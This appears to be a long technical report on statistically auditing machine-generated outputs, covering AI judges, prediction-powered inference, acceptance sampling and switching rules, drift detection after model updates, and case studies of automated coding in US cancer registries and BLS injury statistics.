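An AI judge is a second model that marks outputs as right or wrong. It can check all 100,000 documents, but it makes mistakes, so the office needs human labels to measure how often it accepts right outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses these two rates to convert the judge's verdicts into an estimated error rate. Measuring the judge can take more human labels than auditing the outputs directly.

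Choi and colleagues derive a ratio that compares the two. Let θ be the share of outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong ones that it accepts:

η = θ(1 − θ)(a − b)² / [θ√(a(1 − a)) + (1 − θ)√(b(1 − b))]²

η is the number of labels a direct random audit needs, divided by the number an audit using the judge needs for the same precision. The judge saves labels if η is above 1. The formula favors the judge because it assumes unlimited judge verdicts and the ideal mix of right and wrong outputs for testing the judge.

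Suppose the agency's judge accepts 95% of right documents and 30% of wrong ones. It agrees with the truth on 94% of documents, which sounds impressive until one notices that a judge accepting everything would score 97.1%. It flags 6.9% of the documents, and more than two-thirds of those are right. The ratio is:

0.971 · 0.029 · 0.65² / (0.971 · 0.218 + 0.029 · 0.458)² ≈ 0.24

Using the judge therefore takes more than four times as many labels as a direct audit. To match 1,000 direct inspections, reviewers would have to label about 4,000 right documents and 250 wrong ones. Finding 250 wrong documents by random checks would take about 8,600 inspections. For the judge to require only as many labels as a direct audit while still accepting 30% of wrong documents, it would have to accept about 98.9% of right ones.

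Choi and colleagues tested real judges by having each of eight models mark the other seven models' answers. On MMLU-Pro, only six of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1, and on MMMU-Pro none did. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, with 89% of verdicts right and a ratio of 1.45. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of verdicts were right, but the ratio was only 0.25. On the image questions of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and this difference was too small to save labels.

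The judge's own running costs raise the bar further. Let q be the share of outputs it accepts, c_J the price of one verdict and c_H the price of one human label. The judge is cheaper than a direct audit if:

(√A + √(D · c_J/c_H))² < θ(1 − θ)

A is the denominator of η divided by (a − b)², and D is q(1 − q)/(a − b)². At prices from October 2026, four of the six successful pairs would pay for themselves if a human label cost more than $0.80. The other two would do so only if a label cost at least $4.33 and $21.55, respectively. For the agency's judge, A alone exceeds the right-hand side, so no label price would make it worthwhile.

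These tests used multiple-choice questions, and a judge that can compare a value with a scanned page may do better. Still, the result shows that accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate a judge, so an office should separately measure how often the judge accepts correct outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones.

### Adding a judge to a random sample

The previous method uses human labels only to measure the judge. If the labelled documents are themselves a random sample, they also provide a direct estimate of the error rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine both sources. In its simplest form, prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the error rate that reviewers find in the sample and adjusts it for how typical the sample looks to the judge:

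p̂ = y + λ · (F_all − F_sample)

Here y is the error rate in the human-labelled sample, F_all is the share of all outputs that the judge flags, and F_sample is the share of the sample that it flags. The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, estimates λ from the labels and brings it close to zero if the judge is useless.

Suppose reviewers find 29 errors in the agency's sample of 1,000. The judge flags 8% of the sample but only 6.9% of all documents, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of errors than the full set. With λ = 1, the estimate drops from 2.9% to 1.8%, which is too large a correction because so many of the judge's flags are false. The best value of λ for this judge is about 0.29, which gives 2.6%.

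Like Shekhar and colleagues' correction in financial audits, the adjustment introduces no bias when λ is fixed, but a bad judge can still add noise. With λ = 1, the agency's judge would nearly double the variance of an estimate based on the human labels alone. With the best λ, it would cut that variance by 19%. The agency could therefore reach the same precision with almost a fifth fewer human labels, whereas using the judge alone quadrupled the number of labels needed.

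The office does not know the best λ, and learning it from a small sample introduces errors of its own. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when PPI++ does worse than human labels alone. For normally distributed data, the correlation between the judge's and the reviewers' labels has to exceed:

1 / √(n − 2)

With 20 labels, the threshold is 0.24. A safer version splits the labels in half, learns λ on each half and applies it to the other. This avoids bias but raises the threshold to 0.35.

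The split version needs more labels when errors are rare. The agency's judge has a correlation of 0.43 with the truth, which would justify the split version from about 15 labels if the data were normally distributed. But a random sample of 20 documents contains no errors 55% of the time, and such a sample cannot be used to measure how well the judge spots them. Under Mani and colleagues' exact formula, the split version breaks even for the agency at about 120 labels. With 1,000 labels, it reduces the variance by 16%, close to the ideal 19%.

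The version that uses the same labels for both steps can also produce intervals that are too narrow. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labels, its intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time. The usual variance formula treats λ as known, so it shows an improvement even when the judge has made the estimate worse. An office should use the split version or estimate λ from an earlier month's labels.

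### How many human reviews are still needed

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same idea into a planning formula. Let n* be the number of reviews a purely human audit would need, N the number of outputs the judge marks, and R² the squared correlation between the judge's predictions and the human ratings. Solving Kim's variance equation for the number of human reviews gives:

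n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

If a human audit would need 200 reviews and R² is 0.7, then 65 reviews are enough when the judge marks 2,000 outputs. Additional verdicts from the judge help less and less, because n can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. For the agency's judge, R² is about 0.19, so 816 reviews would be enough instead of 1,000. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of correct documents instead of 5%, the number would fall to about 540.

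These calculated figures depend on R², which the office has to estimate from a pilot. If the pilot suggests 0.7 but the true figure is 0.5, the 65 reviews will be equivalent to only about 126 reviews instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value of R².

When a judge is more reliable on some kinds of output than others, the office can shift reviews to the kinds the judge handles badly. In Kim's example with two groups of 500 outputs, the best design needs 33 reviews in the group where R² is 0.8 and 61 in the group where it is 0.3. The gain over sampling both groups at the same rate is usually modest. It reached 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

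The office can also use the judge's verdict to form strata, as it would a confidence score. For the agency, 29% of the flagged documents are wrong, compared with 0.9% of the accepted ones. With Neyman allocation, reviewing about 135 flagged documents and 385 accepted ones would be as precise as reviewing a simple random sample of 1,000. That assumes the agency knows roughly how many errors each group contains. Proportional sampling would save only 19% of the reviews, the same as PPI. If a verdict costs one cent, judging all 100,000 documents costs $1,000, so saving 480 reviews pays off when a review costs more than about $2.10.

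*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues) tested this kind of grouping on models that rated how relevant documents were to search queries. With documents grouped by the model's own rating, estimating its average error took 12% to 76% fewer human labels. Some of the saving may come from stopping too early, because the procedure checks a Wald confidence interval after every label. Grouping sometimes increased the number of labels needed to estimate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. In the worst case it took 3,025 labels instead of 1,298, partly because more than 85% of the ratings fell into one group.

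None of these methods corrects reviewers' mistakes. If the agency's reviewers report 3.3% when the true rate is 2.9%, PPI will also converge on 3.3%, with a narrower interval around the wrong figure. Choi and colleagues show how to correct a judge's measured accuracy for reviewer error, but the correction assumes that the judge and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. That assumption fails if reviewers can see the judge's verdict, or if both misread the same faint scan. The agency should therefore hide the judge's verdicts from reviewers and have an expert decide a sample of the cases, including some on which the reviewers and the judge all agreed.

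## Auditing a continuing stream as models and documents change

The agency receives another 100,000 documents every month. Quality engineers have rules for reducing inspection after a long run of good audits and increasing it after bad ones. These rules work best when the process that produces the output stays the same, but an AI system can change suddenly.

### Tightened and reduced inspection

The American military standard *MIL-STD-105E* and its successors combine three sampling plans with rules for switching among them. Inspection starts with the normal plan. The tightened plan usually has the same sample size but allows fewer errors, and the reduced plan has a smaller sample. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the triggers in the international version:

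| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | A running score of good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails |
| Tightened to no sampling | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

The American rules are stricter about reduced inspection. According to the training site CQE Academy, they require ten accepted batches in a row, few errors in total, steady production and approval from the responsible authority. If sampling stops, inspectors check everything until the supplier has corrected the process.

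Suppose the agency treats each working day's 4,100 or so released documents as a batch and sets an acceptance quality limit of 1%. Under the normal plan, reviewers inspect 200 documents and allow five errors. Under the tightened plan, they allow three. At a 1% error rate, the normal plan passes 98% of batches. If the rate jumps to 3%, the normal plan still passes 44% and the tightened plan 15%. The agency would then take about four days on average to switch to tightened inspection and another six to stop sampling, and two or three bad batches would pass in that time.

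An office that uses only the normal plan gives up this protection and, as CQE Academy points out, isn't following the standard. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) lists "data or records" among the things its rules can cover, but the rules are meant mainly for a long series of batches. Their stated purpose is to put economic and psychological pressure on the supplier. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) reports that "supplier" in the revised switching rules includes internal suppliers, so an office could apply those rules to its own AI team.

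### Skipping whole batches

Skip-lot sampling goes further than reduced inspection by accepting some batches unchecked. Under ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), inspectors choose these batches at random, with a set probability. The method is for high-quality products from suppliers with effective quality controls. The main standard's 2026 edition adds skip-lot sampling to the switching rules.

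Skipping batches makes little sense for AI output. If the agency inspected one day's batch in four, it would miss the first day of a faulty update 75% of the time. Checking 50 documents every day takes no more work than checking 200 every fourth day. If the new version gets 10% of documents wrong, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including an error.

### Dodge's continuous plan

In 1943, Harold Dodge published a plan for production lines that do not divide naturally into batches. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

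1. Inspect every output until i in a row are right.
2. Then inspect a random fraction f, and return to step 1 as soon as an inspected output is wrong.

At an error rate of p, full inspection lasts for an average of u = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) outputs. The sampling phase lasts for v = 1/(fp) outputs, of which reviewers inspect fv. The average fraction inspected is therefore (u + fv)/(u + v), which simplifies to:

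F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

Suppose the agency sets i to 100 and f to 5%. At a 1% error rate, full inspection lasts for about 173 documents and sampling for 2,000. Reviewers inspect 173 + 100 = 273 of every 2,173 documents, or 12.6%. If they correct every error they inspect, the remaining error rate is 1% · (1 − 0.126), or 0.87%. The inspection load rises steeply with the error rate:

| True error rate | Share inspected | Error rate after correction |
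|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.51% |

The average outgoing quality limit is about 1.5%. These formulas assume an endless stream, but Mayureesawan found in simulations that they are very good approximations for runs of 2,000 items or more.

At a 1% error rate, the agency would return to full inspection about 41 times a month, which would be hard to staff. In a version Dodge and Torrey proposed in 1951, reviewers who find an error return to full inspection only if they find another among the next k sampled outputs. With k at 100, the agency would return about 17 times a month and inspect 8.1% of documents. This version reacts more slowly when quality suddenly drops, so Dodge and Torrey also proposed one in which reviewers check the next four outputs after any error.

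Dodge's calculation assumes that the process is in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability of error and independence between items. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan limits the outgoing error rate even without statistical control, but the limit is different:

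(1 − f) / (1 + i · f)

For the agency, this is 15.8% instead of 1.5%. To reach 15.8%, the error rate would have to rise whenever sampling began and fall whenever full inspection began. Hryniewicz cites a comparison of this pattern to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector.

An ordinary rise in the error rate does much less damage. Each wrong document in the sampling phase has a 5% chance of inspection, so on average 19 go out before reviewers find one, however high the new rate is. This average holds only if the agency releases documents in order, and only after reviewers have checked the sampled ones ahead of them. If the system processes a day's documents overnight and releases them before morning, full inspection starts after that day's wrong documents have gone out.

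### When the model or prompt changes

AI systems often violate both conditions of statistical control. A new model, a reworded prompt or a redesigned form can change the probability of error from one document to the next. The military specification *MIL-R-48233A(MI)* requires each batch to come from "one unchanged process" and does not allow a sample to represent earlier or later units. By that standard, a year of accepted batches from one model version cannot be used to judge the next version.

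The office may not know that the version has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an online interface. All nine had dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five documented a way to request a fixed version. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in its published safety evaluation.

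Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes by sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints (online addresses where a provider serves a model). They compared the probabilities of the first token in the replies across successive 24-hour periods. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or one every 14 months per endpoint, with none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Only two of the providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes replied, and neither would give details.

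This test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, so an office could run it alongside its audits. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. The test also cannot distinguish a new model from a change in server software or show whether extraction has become worse, so an alarm should prompt a fresh sample of documents.

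### When one fault repeats

Errors in AI output are often not independent either. If a model misreads a box on one form, it will probably misread the same box on thousands of copies. The design effect, which earlier described fields within a document, also applies to documents that share a template:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sampled documents per template, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 20 documents per template and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 · 0.3 = 6.7. A plan that needs 299 independent documents then needs about 2,000 of these correlated documents, and a sample of 299 of them is only as informative as 45 independent ones.

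Kaur notes that using the design effect to shrink the sample size in a binomial calculation is a rough approximation. The exact number of documents needed depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose the system gets about 31% of documents wrong in 3.3% of templates and none wrong in the others, which gives an overall error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.3. Reviewers would need to check 20 documents from each of 91 templates, or 1,820 documents, for a 95% chance of finding an error.

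How the office draws its sample also affects how much information the sample provides. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) measured this on 946 documents of 3 to 197 sentences each, using samples of about 1,000 sentences to set a score threshold. When the sentences were drawn independently at random, the sample was equivalent to about 1,000 independent observations. Drawing whole documents instead reduced that number by a factor of 3.1 at 80% coverage and 1.6 at 95%.

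If the agency draws documents at random from all 90,000, a sample of 299 with no errors still rules out a 1% error rate in that batch, however the errors cluster. It needs the larger sample if it draws groups of documents with the same template, or if it wants to make a claim about templates it has not yet received. It can avoid most of the extra work by spreading the sample over more templates. A sample of one document from each of 299 templates has a design effect of 1. If the agency selects templates with probability proportional to their number of documents, it does not need to weight the results.

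A random sample can easily miss a template that few documents use, so the agency should also check the first few documents from every new template. It should leave these checks out of the estimated error rate. If a fault affects 30% of a template's documents, checking nine gives a 96% chance of seeing it.

### Forming the batches

The agency can form sensible batches only if it records how it produced each output. It should store the exact model version, prompt and settings with every output, along with the document's type, template and source. It should also record the scanning and text-recognition software, because an update to either can cause new errors.

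A separate batch for every combination of document type and source would leave too few documents in each. With ten document types and 20 sources, the 90,000 released documents would form 200 batches averaging 450 documents. Ruling out a 1% error rate in each would require reviewers to check roughly half of all documents. If the agency instead forms ten batches of 9,000 by document type, a zero-error plan requires 294 documents per batch, or 2,940 a month. The agency can spread each sample across the sources and give a source its own batch if its documents turn out to have more errors.

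Every change of model version should start a new batch, even mid-month, so that good documents from the old version do not mask a high error rate in the new one.

When reviewers find an error, they can also use these records to look up other documents with the same template and model version and check a few for the same fault. If the fault recurs, the agency should withhold the whole group and rerun or review it.

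### Detecting a change between audits

A control chart is a simple way to monitor a process over time. Reviewers inspect the same number of outputs each day and raise an alarm when the number of errors exceeds the usual average by more than three standard deviations. If they inspect 200 outputs a day and the usual error rate is 1%, they expect two errors a day and raise the alarm at seven.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that a daily limit would ignore:

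S_new = max(0, S_old + d − k)

Here d is the day's number of errors, and k lies between the number expected at the usual rate and the number expected at the rate the office wants to detect. The agency could use k = 3 and raise an alarm when S reaches 5. The two charts then perform as follows:

| Chart | Average days between false alarms at 1% | Average days to detect 2% | Average days to detect 3% |
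|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart | 233 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| CUSUM | 197 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

The CUSUM detects a doubling of the error rate much sooner, with only slightly more false alarms. It still takes about 1,000 inspections, or almost two months for an agency that checks 600 documents a month. Both charts can miss a fault confined to a small group of documents. Several copies of one faulty form in a day's sample can also trigger an alarm when the overall error rate has barely changed.

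Sequential change detection extends the betting methods and confidence sequences used for single audits, so the office can look at the results after every inspection and still limit the chance of a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many from an AI judge, and uses the human labels to correct the judge's bias, as in prediction-powered inference. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance.

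In a test on a small question-answering model, each step supplied one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450. The improvement was small because the human labels still supplied much of the evidence. The test also allowed a high risk of false alarms, up to 25%, and allowing less would have delayed detection further.

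Averaging the error rate over the whole period since deployment can hide a recent change. Suppose the agency's system runs for a year with a 1% error rate, then an update raises it to 3%. The average reaches 2% only after another year. The agency should therefore restart the average at every known update and add a CUSUM to detect changes it does not know about.

Monitoring the confidence scores requires no human labels. The agency processes about 4,500 documents a day, so random variation in the daily share above the release threshold has a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. A drop from 90% to 88% would be noticeable the same day.

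However, a shift in the scores does not show that accuracy has changed. A new supplier's faint scans might lower the scores without adding errors among released documents. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) finds that methods for detecting shifts in the data often raise alarms over harmless ones. It favours tracking disagreement between models instead. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) aims to estimate how much each observed shift affects performance, so that engineers can decide which problems to fix first.

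The scores can also stay the same while accuracy falls. If a redesigned form swaps two boxes, the model may copy the wrong date every time with a confidence of 0.999. Zhang and colleagues note that label-free methods can guarantee a cap on false alarms only under assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate. In one of their image tests, the label-free method never raised an alarm, although the average error rate had passed the limit. An office whose scores are unreliable should use score monitoring to decide when to take extra samples, and continue its random audit even when the scores look normal.

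### Restarting after an update

It is safest to catch a bad update before using it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block a new model version until it meets set standards. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often two versions handle the same request differently, such as when one answers it and the other passes it to a person. This measure misses changes in the answers themselves, so the paper recommends scoring their correctness as well.

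In document extraction, the agency can run the new version on 5,000 documents from last month and compare the extracted values with the stored ones. If 98% of the documents have identical outputs, the two versions' error rates on this set can differ by at most two percentage points, because identical outputs are either both right or both wrong.

Suppose the old and new versions of a model process the same 5,000 documents and their outputs differ on 100. Reviewers need to check only those 100 to compare the versions' error rates. If only the new version is wrong in 50 of them and only the old version is wrong in 20, the new version's error rate on the full set is 0.6 percentage points higher ((50 − 20)/5,000). Running the new version twice would show how many differences come from random variation between runs.

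This comparison uses last month's documents, so the agency still needs to check the new version on current ones. One way is to change Dodge's plan so that full inspection resumes whenever the recorded version changes. With i at 100, sampling would resume after an average of about 173 inspections if the new version had a 1% error rate, and about 3,400 if it had a 5% error rate. The agency should also recertify its release threshold before releasing documents based on the new version's scores.

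## How cancer registries and official statistics check automated coding

The agency in the earlier examples is invented, but some real offices release machine-coded records every day and have published how they check them. US cancer registries began coding pathology reports automatically in 2021, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used machine coding for workplace injuries since its 2014 survey. Such accounts are rare elsewhere. *Automated data collection in cancer care*, a 2025 survey of registries in Britain and the rest of Europe, found no literature on how they use automation.

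### Pathology reports in US cancer registries

The US National Cancer Institute's Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results programme (SEER) covers about 48% of the US population and more than 850,000 new cases a year. For many cancers, the first definite diagnosis appears as free text in a pathologist's report. The registry has to turn this text into codes for the cancer's site, histology (its type of tissue or cell), behaviour (such as benign or malignant) and laterality (left or right side).

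SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter of the manual for the registries' shared software, explains how a model divides the work. For each report, the model returns one flag for the report as a whole and five for individual fields:

| Result from the model | Who codes the report | Random check in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Report-wide flag is true | Software | None mentioned |
| Only the field-level flags are true | Software | A sample goes to a person |
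| A required field-level flag is false | A person | Not needed |

According to the manual, accuracy in the first group is above 97%, both for each field and for all fields together. The manual describes the model as "not quite as confident" about the second group. The registries asked that some combinations of site and histology always go to a person.

The software also shows the people who code the remaining reports up to three suggested codes per field, each with a score. According to the manual, the score "does not indicate probability". It only ranks the suggestions, all of which may be wrong. This is a sensible use of a score that ranks outputs but is not calibrated.

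The check on the second group is a true audit sample because the reports a person reviews are chosen at random. A flowchart in SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023) sets the sample at 10%, but a fixed percentage gives small registries a weak test. Suppose a registry wants to rule out an error rate of 3% with a 5% risk of being wrong. With 2,000 reports a year in this group, it would check 200 and could allow only one error. With 20,000 reports, it would check 2,000 and could allow about 47. If the true error rate were 2%, the small registry would pass about 8% of the time and the large one about 90%.

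Registries may also check the first group. Heidi Hanson of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which helped develop the model, says in OLCF's *New algorithm classifies US cancer reports 18× faster than traditional methods* that registrars "review a subset of reports that meet the confidence threshold". She does not say how they choose the subset or whether it includes reports with the report-wide flag.

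A modest random sample would be enough to test the national average error rate. In *AI in Medicine*, Hanson (2024) put the automatically coded share at about 32% of reports, or some 270,000, on one slide and at 23–27% on another, with accuracy above 98% in both cases. A plan that accepts a 2% error rate and rejects a 3% one, with a 5% risk of getting either decision wrong, takes about 2,600 checks, or 1% of the 270,000 reports. Testing each of the 22 participating registries to the same standard would take nearly 50,000 checks, but only separate tests could reveal that the model works badly in one state.

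Another weakness is that coders who manually screen the sampled reports can accept a suggested code with one click, which makes automation bias more likely. The registries could hide the suggestions on sampled reports.

### How a 97% target treats rare cancers

The registries' model reaches its accuracy target by abstaining. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, describe a related model, which they developed on about 1.04 million reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. For every field, the model can choose an extra answer, "abstain". If it gives the right code a probability of p and abstention a probability of q, its training penalty is:

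(1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/p) + α · ln(1/(1 − q))

Raising q shrinks the first term, which penalises wrong codes, but increases the second, which penalises abstention. The developers adjust α for each field until the accuracy of the answered reports is between 97% and 98%. This is what the model did to each field:

| Field | Accuracy with no abstentions | Share withheld | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
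| Site | 91.8% | 17.5% | 97.6% |
| Subsite | 68.7% | 72.0% | 97.5% |
| Histology | 78.6% | 78.5% | 97.5% |
| Laterality | 91.7% | 21.5% | 97.6% |
| Behaviour | 98.0% | 0.3% | 97.9% |
| All five | 52.2% | 87.3% | 97.5% |

The model answered all five fields for only 13% of reports, partly because it ranked its answers poorly. According to Kotte's formula for the smallest possible deferral, if the model without abstentions had ranked its histology answers perfectly, it could have reached the same accuracy by withholding 19% of them instead of 78.5%.

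With so many reports, chance hardly affects the measured accuracy, so a certified threshold would add little. The greater danger is that the average hides errors on rare cancers. The model coded 39.8% of reports on ductal carcinoma, the most common breast cancer, and nearly all of those codes were right. It withheld 94.1% of the reports labelled as mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma, and essentially none of the other 5.9% received the right code. When it assigned one of the less common breast histologies, it was right only 4.8% of the time.

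Some of these mismatches may be errors in the reference codes. Registrars often code a tumour from several documents, while the model uses one report, which may mention only the ductal part. Either way, a registry that relied on the 97% figure would record some rare cancers as common ones. Sending rare histologies to a person won't fully prevent this if they are selected by predicted code, because a mixed carcinoma that the model codes as ductal would not be selected. Checking a random sample of the reports coded as ductal could find such cases.

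Accuracy can also fall when a model moves to another registry. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) tuned an earlier version of the model on Louisiana and Kentucky reports and tested it on reports from Utah and New Jersey. For site, behaviour and laterality together, accuracy on the reports the model answered fell from 95.6% to 93.9%, which raised the error rate by about 40%, even though the model abstained slightly more often. With histology and grade included, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 67.9%. Abstention gave some protection against unfamiliar reports but did not prevent these drops.

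### Reports that the software rejects

Another model first decides whether a report is "reportable", meaning it concerns a cancer the registry has to record. The registry uses rejected reports to update its information about the patient, but nobody codes them. Some registries then delete them. According to 2024 slides from the National Cancer Institute (NCI), registries are authorised to hold information only on cancer cases.

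Wrongly rejecting a report is worse than miscoding it, because the cancer may go uncounted and the report may be deleted. SEER's software lets a registry set aside a random selection of rejected reports for quality control before deletion, after which no audit could recover the text. If one rejected report in 200 were reportable, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such report 78% of the time. To rule out a rate that high with a 5% risk of error, a registry would need to find no wrong rejections in a random sample of 598.

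Registries can also find missed cancers through other records. They have an average of about 3.6 records per case, according to NCI's slides, and they also receive hospital abstracts and death certificates. A registry could count how often one of these reveals a cancer whose pathology report the model had rejected. That count would miss patients who appear in no other record, so it can supplement the random sample but not replace it.

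### A Seattle model in Kentucky

NCI trained one version of the reportability model on Seattle reports from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on Seattle reports from 2021 and 2022. Its accuracy was 99.7%, almost the same as in a test with randomly chosen Seattle reports from all years, and the developers saw no sign of drift over time. Neither test measured the model's accuracy on reports from outside Seattle.

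*In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Kentucky's registry adopted the model in November 2023. The initial version had an accuracy of 98.6% in Seattle. On a test set of 418,166 Kentucky reports, it wrongly flagged 18.3% of the non-reportable reports, and its accuracy, calculated from the published rates, was about 88%. The team suggests that pathologists in the two places use different terminology.

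They therefore trained a new model from scratch on 1.38 million Kentucky reports. A missed cancer matters more to them than an unnecessary review, so they tried three ways of weighting the two kinds of error:

| Model | False-positive rate | Share of reportable reports missed |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle model | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| Kentucky, no weighting | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Kentucky, 15 to 1 | 9.7% | 0.3% |
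| Kentucky, 30 to 1 | 12.8% | 0.2% |

They wanted the lowest miss rate with a false-positive rate below 10%, so they chose the 15-to-1 version. It made 25,448 false positives in the test set, compared with about 48,000 for the Seattle model. The miss rate was 0.01% for breast cancer and 0.05% for lung cancer, but much higher for rare cancers of the tongue, mouth and gums.

The test set matches the registry's real stream of reports much better than Seattle's data did, but it has a serious gap. The Seattle model had rejected about half of the reports in it, some 209,000, and nobody had read them when the team assembled the set. The test counts them all as non-reportable, which creates verification bias. If the Seattle model missed a cancer among them, the test counts the rejection as correct, and if the Kentucky model finds that cancer, the test counts it as a false positive. The comparison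 therefore favours the Seattle model, and the true miss rates of both models could be higher than the published ones.

### Errors in Kentucky's labels

To check the labels, Hands and colleagues drew 300 reports labelled reportable and 300 labelled non-reportable. Two specialists who had not assigned the original labels classified each report independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The team chose the sample size with a power calculation. If the true share of reportable reports in the sample was 44% instead of 50%, checking 600 reports would give an 84% chance of detecting the difference. If the true share was 40%, the chance would be 99.9%.

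The reviewers found that 239 of the 600 reports were reportable, or 39.8%. They overturned 62 of the 300 positive labels but only one of the 300 negative ones. The paper describes this as a fall in the estimated share of positives from 50.0% to 39.8%, but the 50% came from the way the team drew the sample. In the full test set, 37.0% of the reports had a positive label. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives:

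0.370 · 238/300 + 0.630 · 1/300 ≈ 29.5%

The better summary is therefore a fall from 37.0% to about 29.5%. The power calculation is also based on the wrong quantity, a change in the share of positives. If reviewers had overturned 60 labels in each group, that share would have stayed at 50% and the test would have detected no change, although a fifth of the labels were wrong. To measure how reliable its labels are, an office should choose a sample large enough to estimate the error rate in each group precisely. Here, reviewers overturned 20.7% of the positives, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points either way.

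These label errors also make the new Kentucky model's published false-positive rate too low, because the model had learned to repeat them. It classified 61 of the 62 overturned reports as reportable. Scaled up to the full test set, that adds about 31,000 false positives that were counted as correct, which raises the rate from 9.7% to about 19%. The Seattle model's rate would presumably rise as well, so the Kentucky model may still be better, but its reviewers will have more unnecessary work than the published rate implies.

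Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. The specialist who assigned the original labels worked fast and tried to keep every possible case, and 56 of the 62 overturned reports had the label "Needs Review". The later reviewers applied the national coding rules to the text of a single report. The looser standard may be right for a first filter, but the registry has to choose a standard before it can say how often the model is wrong.

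The review provides less evidence about missed cancers. It included 243 of the reports that the Seattle model had rejected, and the reviewers found nothing reportable in any of them. With a sample of that size, the miss rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 2,600 missed reports in that half of the test set. The team also read 30 of the 478 reports that the Kentucky model had apparently missed and found no reportable cancer in 26 of them, so most of the known misses seem to be label errors. The larger uncertainty is in the rejected reports, and the registry could reduce it by reviewing a bigger random sample of them.

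### Injury codes at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

Each year, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers about workplace injuries and illnesses. An employer might write that a janitor slipped on a wet floor and broke an arm. BLS turns such descriptions into six codes: occupation, nature of the injury, part of the body, event, source and secondary source. Until 2014, people assigned all of them. Now a model assigns a code if its confidence exceeds a set threshold, and people assign the rest.

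BLS first had to find out how accurate its own staff were. Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, describes a careful reference set of 1,000 random cases from the 2011 survey. BLS hid the original codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions, who coded it from scratch without consulting one another. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements. Comparing the original codes and two models with this reference gave:

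| Field | Original human coding | Earlier model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |

The human figures already include automatic consistency checks and reviews at state and national level. Even the experts agreed with one another only 70.4% of the time on average, partly because some descriptions, such as "firefighter/paramedic", fit more than one code. Sending a case to a person therefore does not ensure a correct code in this work.

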